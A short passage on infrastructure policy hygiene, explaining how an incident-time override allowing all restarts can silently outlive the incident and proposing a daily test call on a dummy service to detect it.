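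Broad exceptions often begin as overrides. An engineer permits all restarts during an incident, and nobody removes the permission afterward. The restart limit is still in the policy file, so anyone who reads only that rule will think it works. A daily test call that exceeds the limit on a dummy service would reveal the mistake within a day, provided the dummy service is subject to the same rules as the real ones.
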